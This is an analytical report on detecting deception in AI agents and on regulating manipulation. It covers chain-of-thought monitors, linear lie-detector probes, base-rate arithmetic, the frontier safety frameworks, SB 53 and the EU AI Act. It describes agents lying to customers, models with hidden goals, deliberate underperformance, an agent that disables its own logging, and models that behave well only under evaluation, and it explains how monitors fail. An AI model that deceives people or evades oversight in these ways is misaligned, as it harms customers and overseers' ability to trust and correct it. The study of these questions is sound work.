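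The method works best when the transcript contains the truth. If Dana's agent looked up the retention policy, saw "90 days" and then told her that her records would be deleted today, a competent monitor can catch the contradiction. If the agent never looked it up, the monitor needs its own copy of the policy, and even then it can show only that the statement was false, because the agent may have guessed rather than lied.

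Investigators can learn more by asking the agent further questions. *AI Deception* lists multi-turn cross-examination and checks on whether a model's answers are consistent across tasks. But a model can give inconsistent answers without lying, and some lies can't be detected from the text alone. If two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, and only one of them has such a goal, a monitor that reads only the denials can't tell which one it is.

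### The chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags signs of harm. The operator can then block the reply, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Developers typically reward a model for its final answer without grading the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If Dana's agent had written "the policy is 90 days, but a deadline today may stop her leaving", an investigator would need little other evidence that it had lied to her.

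Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this kind of monitor at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide something about themselves. One assumed that its user was a woman. It used feminine word endings when the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but it denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. The researchers counted a score of 8 or more as a lie.

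The monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. The figure probably overstates how well the monitor detects lies, because Cooney and colleagues built the models after discarding training examples in which the reasoning did not show the hidden belief. This gave an advantage to any detector that reads reasoning.

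The main weakness of monitoring a model's chain of thought is that the reasoning the model writes may not match the computation that produces its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five linked conditions that must all hold for this monitoring to work, and proposes an indicator for each that developers could publish.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to whether it is lying. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models that many properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) also concludes, though using what it calls imperfect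 proxies, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. An incriminating chain of thought would still be strong evidence that a model lied, but a clean one is a poor reason to conclude that it was honest.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its words. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for every token. In one of the mid-sized models that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied, each list has 4,096 numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, turns one such list into a score:

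*s* = (*w* · *h*) / *κ* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The expression *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *κ* keeps the numbers at a convenient size, and *b* shifts every score up or down by the same amount. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)) converts the score *s* into a probability that the statement is a lie. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

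To train the probe, researchers collect transcripts and label each one *y* = +1 if it contains a lie and *y* = −1 if it is honest. They run the model over the transcripts and record the activations. They then use logistic regression, which adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the average penalty, log(1 + exp(−*y* × *s*)). A score of *s* = 2 gives a penalty of 0.13 if the transcript contains a lie and 2.13 if it is honest, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Training the probe does not change the language model. The probe in this example has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, so running it on every reply takes very little compute.

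### Why the labelled lies matter

The probe learns whatever pattern best separates the two groups of examples. That pattern might reflect dishonesty, an instruction to play a part, or just the subject of the conversation. The probe's value depends on whether the examples labelled as lies really are lies, and whether they resemble the lies an investigator wants to catch.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why such examples are hard to find. A false statement may be a reflex. For example, if researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, the model is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A model that plays a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model represents as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer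 may be sincere.

Investigators can distinguish a habit from a strategy by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. For example, they could have a test customer tell Dana's agent, "I've read the retention policy." If the agent repeats the false deadline anyway, it has probably learned a habit. If it drops the deadline and tries another argument, its behaviour looks more like a response to what the customer believes.

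Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, does not solve the labelling problem by itself. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a detector that does not flag their false statements as lies may be right.

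*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training examples matter. The researchers used a common shortcut to produce them. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserted the same reply in both cases, such as the beginning of a sentence about blue whales. They cut the reply off before it was clear whether the statement was true, so the probe had to learn the difference the instruction made. The model did not choose to lie in any of these examples.

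Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, varying the instructions, the facts, and the layer and tokens each probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then tested probes on ten sets of more realistic deception and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

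The standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged only 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test from a set aimed at particular types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. This figure is an upper bound because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. On artificial examples where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types but ranked among the top three for only eight.

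The standard probe wrongly flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the set of tests that includes this case, the probe scored 0.374, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

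Their results also give some reason for optimism, because when they trained a separate probe on part of each test set, it scored at least 0.993 on the rest of that set in nine cases out of ten. The activations therefore contain some usable signal, but a probe that detects it in one setting may not detect it in another. Cooney and colleagues found the same problem. Their three detectors that did not read the chain of thought, two of them probes, had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to hide something.

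### A broader set of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome this by training on far more varied examples. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, split evenly between honest and false, and ranges from short conversations to long tasks with software tools. They also narrowed the target from deception to knowing falsehoods. This avoids having to establish intent, but it still requires evidence of what a model believes, and they accept any one of three kinds.

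The simplest kind is contextual evidence, where the truth is in the text the model is reading. Dana's agent would meet this test if it had just read in a database that the service keeps records for 90 days. In neutral elicitation, researchers remove whatever gives the model a reason to lie and ask again. If the agent reliably answers "90 days" when it hasn't been told to prevent cancellations, it counts as believing that. The remaining kind is belief instilled in training, where the model has learned its training material so well that it must have absorbed the fact. This could apply if the developer had trained the agent thoroughly on the service's policies.

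The training set relies on contextual evidence and well-known facts, because these let researchers label a transcript without studying the particular model. To test whether a probe trained this way can also detect a lie when the text gives no clue, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They trained the eighth themselves to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 test questions about computer chips from business customers, and never recommended it to customers on the free plan.

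The researchers asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. They then removed the chain of thought, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The same denial of the Bird Labs goal is a lie only if the model has that goal. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

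That result comes from one purpose-built model. Across all eight models, with the threshold set to flag no more than 2% of honest answers, the median share of lies caught was 40%, with a range of 5% to 94%. The test also used relatively clear cases, because the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged.

The 5% came from a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English. The probe's limitations may not fully explain this low figure. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of this behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal until something in the conversation brings it up. The Bird Labs model behaved similarly. When its instructions said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials.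 If a model's beliefs depend on the situation, a test before release could miss a lie that appears only in use.

These results answer part of Natarajan and colleagues' objection. A probe trained on broad examples can detect kinds of falsehood it wasn't trained on, and the same probes performed well in tests on coding agents. On the hidden-goal denials, simple linear probes had a median AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the most complex design. This suggests that narrow training examples hurt the earlier probes' performance more than their simple design did. However, the comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and tests.

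The objection still holds in two respects. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, and their results varied so widely that success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. They also did not try to detect deception that avoids false statements, whereas Natarajan and colleagues included evasion and partial truths among the types of deception they studied. The broader probe is therefore a better detector of outright lies, but nobody has yet shown that one probe can detect deception in general.

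### When lies are rare

A lie detector's usefulness depends on how common lies are. Suppose a detector catches 94% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 3% of its honest statements. If a company checks a million statements and 1 in 1,000 is a lie, the detector catches 940 of the 1,000 lies. It also flags 29,970 of the 999,000 honest statements, so only about 3% of its flags are right. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 1,000 hours.

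The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions, each time for a million statements.

| Share of statements that are lies | Lies caught | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 3% | 940 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 0.1% | 940 | 999 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2% | 400 | 19,980 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 3% | 94,000 | 27,000 | 78% |

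If the detector still catches 94% of lies, cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% makes about 48% of its flags correct. That assumption is generous, because a stricter threshold normally misses more lies. The third row uses the median result for the eight models with hidden goals. In the last row, the detector is no better than in the first, but lies are much more common. A company could get closer to that situation by checking only conversations in which customers complained or tried to cancel.

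A regulator can also learn from flags that are individually unreliable. Suppose a retention target raises the share of lies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The share of statements flagged would rise from about 3% to 12%, which would be obvious in a large sample. This comparison assumes that the target does not raise the false-positive rate. This assumption needs checking because, as the Boeing example shows, an instruction to protect a company's interests may be enough to make a probe flag honest answers.

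### What a regulator or court could use

The first obstacle is getting access to the model's activations. Anyone with enough computing power can read those of an open model, which its developer has published for others to run. The developer of a closed model usually controls access to them, and a deployer such as the subscription service sees little more than the model's words, though it may also see some of the reasoning.

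*Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed companies' documentation in May 2026, found that vendors differed in how much of their models' reasoning they showed customers. OpenAI provided only summaries. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but some of its models showed neither by default. Google displayed the reasoning in one of its consoles.

An outside investigator may not always need the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This did about as well as the probe on the hidden-goal denials, catching a median of 39% of lies at the 2% threshold. A developer could share those probabilities without giving access to the model's internals. If an investigator does need activations, running the same version of the model over the full stored transcript can recreate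 them, even if nobody saved them at the time. That requires the developer to keep old versions of the model and the deployer to keep its logs.

The lawyers O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. This concern is most serious when a rule depends on what the model knew. No probe is needed in Dana's case if the rule depends only on whether the statement was false, because the retention policy settles that.

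A bigger gap is that lie detectors can miss statements that are true but misleading. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag the agent if it had told Dana only that cancelling leads to permanent deletion of her records, which is true. Natarajan and colleagues' probe for evasion reached an AUC of 0.999, but on artificial examples that many of their other probes also classified well. For now, Tarsney's test, which is based on the listener's beliefs, is better suited to such statements.

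The probability that a flagged statement is a lie depends on the other evidence. A flag multiplies the odds of a lie by the share of lies the detector catches divided by its false-positive rate. For the Bird Labs result, this is 94 ÷ 3, or about 31. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flag of this quality would meet that standard if the other evidence already made a lie at least 3% likely. Reaching 95% certainty would require other evidence that made a lie about 38% likely.

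The calculation is only as reliable as the error rates used in it. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes it 10% likely that Dana's agent lied. If its probe performs as well as the one for Bird Labs, a flag raises this to 78%. If it performs like the one for the maths model, which caught 5% of lies at a threshold set for 2% false positives, a flag raises it only to about 22%. Published error rates can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration mistake in the code behind an influential earlier probe, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

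A court would therefore need error rates for the same version of the model and a similar kind of statement. Measuring those rates requires known lies from that model, and proving that they are lies requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues call this circularity a basic constraint on the field. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. In Dana's case, an investigator could remove the retention target and ask the agent about the policy. That test might be more persuasive than a detector's score and would be easier to explain to a judge.

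A clean score is even weaker evidence of honesty than a flag is of lying. If a lie was 50% likely beforehand, a clean score from a probe that catches 40% of lies would lower that only to about 38%.

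## Duties on developers before and after release

A court that examines an agent's statement to a customer acts after the harm, often without good evidence of what the model represented as true. Lawmakers can also act earlier by placing duties on the developer. Several recent rules use a method that AI companies first wrote for themselves, mainly to deal with weapons and cyberattacks. The developer names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold at the level where a model could cause severe harm. It tests each new model against the threshold, adds safeguards if the model reaches it, and reports the results. Outsiders may then check the work.

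Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in this scheme. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's new threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls such thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations with people, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". For its misuse thresholds, Google measures additional harm against a world without generative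 AI.

Google labels the level "exploratory", describes research on the subject as nascent and warns that it may change the level substantially. It also treats manipulation only as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model's capabilities. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. That tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation.

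Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning" tests to see how close the model is to each Critical Capability Level. It also sets an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach a level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts, and tests whether people can get round them. Staff then write a safety case, a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the case before the model is released. Google may revise it later if incidents or monitoring reveal something new.

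This procedure leaves the company a lot of discretion. When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

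Updates are another weak point, because Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has gained meaningful new capabilities and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. It judges the gain partly by the model's size and scores on general benchmarks, which would not necessarily reveal a change like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o. Google may run lighter versions of its early warning tests instead, but the framework does not require it to.

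In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level of manipulation that the framework treats as critical. Yet the same model strongly influenced people's beliefs about investments in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, on which Google bases its tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, including an assessment against the level and a section on independent outside testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but none on manipulation. The framework requires its formal safeguard process only for models that reach a threshold.

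### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, in April 2025, dropped the persuasion category and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI narrowed the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed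 solutions across society. It said it would continue to study persuasion, forbid the use of its products to manipulate political views, and investigate influence operations.

Critics objected that OpenAI was becoming less cautious at the wrong time. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in 2026, support this concern about capability, since AI systems out-argued elite debaters. The evidence on the severity of harm is more favourable to OpenAI, because the eight-week covert campaign that Velez and colleagues ran barely changed political views, and even the large effects of open persuasion mostly faded within months.

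Google partly agrees with this reasoning. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But it kept the tests, which seems the better choice. A ban on political manipulation lets a company act against users it catches, but it does not measure how persuasive the next model will be, and it does not cover commercial manipulation.

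### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Providers may comply in another way, but those that follow the Code are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

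Signatories of the Code whose models carry systemic risk must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess this risk for the EU, although it had removed it from its own framework three months before the Code appeared. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, which the company carries out under its own framework.

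Before release, a provider must notify the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. It must also submit a general safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. The provider then tests the model in the forms people are likely to use, including as an agent that has tools and pursues a goal over many steps. This improves on benchmarks that send one prompt and grade one reply.

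The provider combines these tests with scenarios, estimates of harm, outside evaluations and information from monitoring. It must use capability tiers and a safety margin for errors in its assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The provider should send the AI Office a report on the version being released by the time it goes on the market, although a provider acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late. After release, the provider must report serious incidents, investigate them and propose what regulators should do.

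The Code does not specify how much manipulation is too much. It lets providers choose methods they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", as long as they justify the choice. Each signatory can in effect set its own threshold, so Google could rely on its exploratory level while another company used a stricter or looser one. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it would have no agreed measure of dangerous manipulation to judge it against.

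### When a model deceives its developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

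Deception by a model is a reportable incident only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- The behaviour happens outside an evaluation that was meant to provoke it.
- The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

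Suppose a company's coding agent switches off part of the system that records its actions, then tells the engineers that the records are complete. If this happened during ordinary work, the first three conditions would probably be met, but the company would still have to decide whether the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If researchers had built the situation to see whether the agent would tamper with its records, the company would not have to report it. The case is harder when a model deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills. Under the statute's wording, the exception should not apply, because the test is an evaluation but is not meant to provoke deception.

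SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so regulators and courts will have to resolve the old problem of intent. The duty to report also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor. Regulators should therefore be cautious about treating an absence of reports as evidence that no incidents occurred.

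SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that California's law and a similar one in New York tie their heavier duties to the developer's size. This avoids some of the EU's difficulty in classifying each system by its risk, but it can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

### Outside audits and the White House Accord

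A developer that writes the threshold, runs the test and marks the result has an obvious conflict of interest. Outside auditors can reduce it, and six companies have now promised to hire them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

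*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outsider then assesses the controls again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

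The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

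These promises create no legal duties. Trump called them morally binding and argued that AI companies should police themselves. Stan also reports that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Under the promises, companies must hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The standards will be internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are weak.

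It is also uncertain whether the audits will cover manipulation. The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems. Its reference to alignment could include a model that deceives its developer, but Mascellino does not report any mention of models that manipulate the public. An auditor might still examine manipulation at Google, whose framework includes it, but might have no reason to do so at a company whose framework leaves it out.

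A useful audit of manipulation would take longer and cost more than most software audits, because the auditor would need human participants or good data from real use. An auditor who repeats a developer's trials should choose at least some of the topics independently and confirm that the tested version is the one on sale.

### Why agents fit the AI Act poorly

The EU's rules have more legal force than the accord, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they are poorly suited to agents. The AI Act largely treats AI as a product that a company can assess before sale, with stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. But an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and instructions it receives later. The same model may be harmless when it summarises documents but dangerous when it can move money or negotiate with customers.

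The first criticism of the EU AI Act is that it relies on self-regulation. Companies mostly classify their own systems and decide whether they comply, without needing a regulator's approval before release. Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more precise, but the people who write them come largely from industry. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% to one of the Act's risk categories. Agents are even harder to classify because one agent can do many jobs. The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

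Divided enforcement causes further problems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities generally supervise the high-risk systems that companies build with them. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both. A business that builds an agent on another company's model can therefore have a different regulator from the model's developer, and after an incident each regulator may hold only part of the evidence. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but that link may be unclear when the harm came from a combination of the model, a tool and the deployer's instructions. People who are harmed cannot sue under the AI Act itself, though they may be able to use other laws.

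The remaining weakness is a lack of resources. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. METR, a private organisation that tests AI systems, has 30 employees, who work almost entirely on the risks of advanced agents. Gardhouse and colleagues also compare salaries for technical staff.

| Employer | Base salary for technical roles |
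|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 |

Even the UK's public institute offers salaries above the top of the AI Office's range, though the roles are not identical and the company figures come from salary-reporting websites. The AI Office also lacks a clear plan for obtaining the computing power it needs to test advanced models, while the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

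The staffing comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the AI Office can make developers and outside evaluators do most of the testing. But it still needs enough specialists to recognise a bad test, especially a test of manipulation, where the choice of topic or control group can change the result completely.

Some of these criticisms would apply to any general-purpose AI system. The argument most specific to agents is that important risks appear only after release, when somebody gives the model a goal and the means to pursue it. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators monitor agents' behavior continuously, instead of relying on occasional reports, and pool the information they already collect. To detect manipulation, regulators could compare conversations sampled before and after a deployer changes an agent's target. They would need strong privacy protections, since people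 tell these systems a great deal about themselves.

### Whether manipulation can have a threshold

Continuous monitoring would also help with a deeper objection, that manipulation may have no natural threshold. The danger from biological weapons is also a matter of degree, but testers can at least check whether a model helps someone complete the steps needed to make one. Influence increases gradually and depends on who is talking to the model, about what, and in what circumstances. King concludes from the uneven results of Google DeepMind's trial that success in one domain does not predict success in another. An average over all topics could hide a serious danger in finance, while a limit based on the worst result could restrict a model that is harmless on almost every other topic.

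The harm also depends on how many people the model reaches. Suppose an unfair tactic stops one extra customer in 100 from leaving, and each of these customers loses $100. Among 1,000 customers who try to leave, the total loss is $1,000. Among 10 million customers, it is $10 million. The model is equally capable in both cases, so a capability test before release cannot show which loss will occur.

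The case for thresholds is mainly practical. Regulators often have to draw lines on a continuous scale, as they do with speed limits. A developer that commits in advance to act on a particular result will find it harder to explain that result away when a launch is approaching. Without a threshold to test against, a company would also have little reason to pay for a trial with 10,000 people.

The objection therefore seems right about a single, universal threshold but does not justify abandoning thresholds. Developers could set separate thresholds for areas such as finance, health and politics, and use them to decide when a model needs closer study or stronger safeguards. They should not treat a result below the threshold as proof of safety, particularly for agents. King wrote in March 2026 that the next stage of Google DeepMind's research would examine how agentic capabilities, audio, video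 and images contribute to manipulation.

None of these duties would cover the cancellation example. Dana's $180 loss is far below any company's definition of severe harm, and the subscription service is an ordinary business, not the kind of malicious user Google's threshold addresses. The Code of Practice concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. SB 53 makes deception of the developer reportable, but Dana is a customer, and even a fraud that the agent committed without supervision would count as catastrophic only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, which would take over 5.5 million customers like her. The service is also a deployer, while these rules apply mainly to the developer, who may never have tested the model with a 5% cancellation target. At most, Dana might be protected indirectly, if the developer's efforts to pass its own tests also made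 the model less likely to invent deadlines.

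## The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable. It is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic harm, and it applies to a shop that uses an agent as well as to the agent's developer. Two of its bans concern manipulation, and both took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation.

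The Act leaves most of its important terms undefined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) fill many of the gaps, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these are true:

- Someone markets an AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it.
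- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- A plausible causal link connects the technique, the distortion and the harm.

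### Marketing or using the system

The European Commission broadly interprets the requirement that a system be marketed or used. The ban applies whether or not a company charges for its system, and it covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside the EU. "Use" includes misuse that the developer did not foresee. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5.

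Providers and deployers are each responsible for what they control. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation and forbid prohibited practices in its terms of use. A deployer must not bypass those safeguards, and the ban applies to it regardless of its contract with the provider.

Research before a system goes on the market is exempt. The Commission gives the example of studying how people respond to deceptive stimuli from an AI system, which seems to allow trials like the one Akbulut and colleagues ran. However, the exemption doesn't cover a company that tests its product on the public in real-world conditions.

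### The three kinds of technique

Subliminal techniques influence people below conscious awareness, for example with an image shown too briefly to notice or a voice hidden under other sounds. Most of the Commission's examples need pictures, sound or touch, so they hardly apply to an agent that only writes text.

The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. The person may notice the pressure and still be unable to resist it.

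The Commission says the ban can cover manipulation that no human intended, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate. A system may learn manipulative tactics from its training data, or because such tactics earned it higher ratings from people during training. The ban can also cover unintended use of deceptive techniques, which present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. An authority therefore does not have to prove what the model represented as true, so it avoids most of the difficulties of lie detection.

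The Commission interprets "purposefully" to exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company could still argue in court, with some basis, that the word requires more than this.

A similar exception covers hallucinations. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it protects a provider that has told users the system may produce misleading information. The Commission is more cautious, and says only that a system that incidentally produces false information "may not" count as deceptive. This applies in particular if the provider has informed users of the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses it for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections. A notice under the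 chat window that AI can make mistakes would probably not be enough. The false information must also be incidental, which is hard to claim if it appears mainly when a customer is about to leave.

Another of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well, and then resumes the undesired behaviour. The ban may cover this if significant harm is reasonably likely. That threshold is much lower than the one in California's SB 53, which requires developers to report such deception only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But Article 5(1)(a) is awkward to apply to this example because the system deceives an evaluator. An authority would have to show that the deception changed the evaluator's decision, such as by leading them to approve the system, and that someone was likely to be harmed as a result.

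### Material distortion of behaviour

The European Commission says the ban applies only if a system substantially impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. To make one, she needs to know her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may be influencing her. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective manipulative goodbye kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer than a polite one. An authority might struggle to call that change in behaviour substantial.

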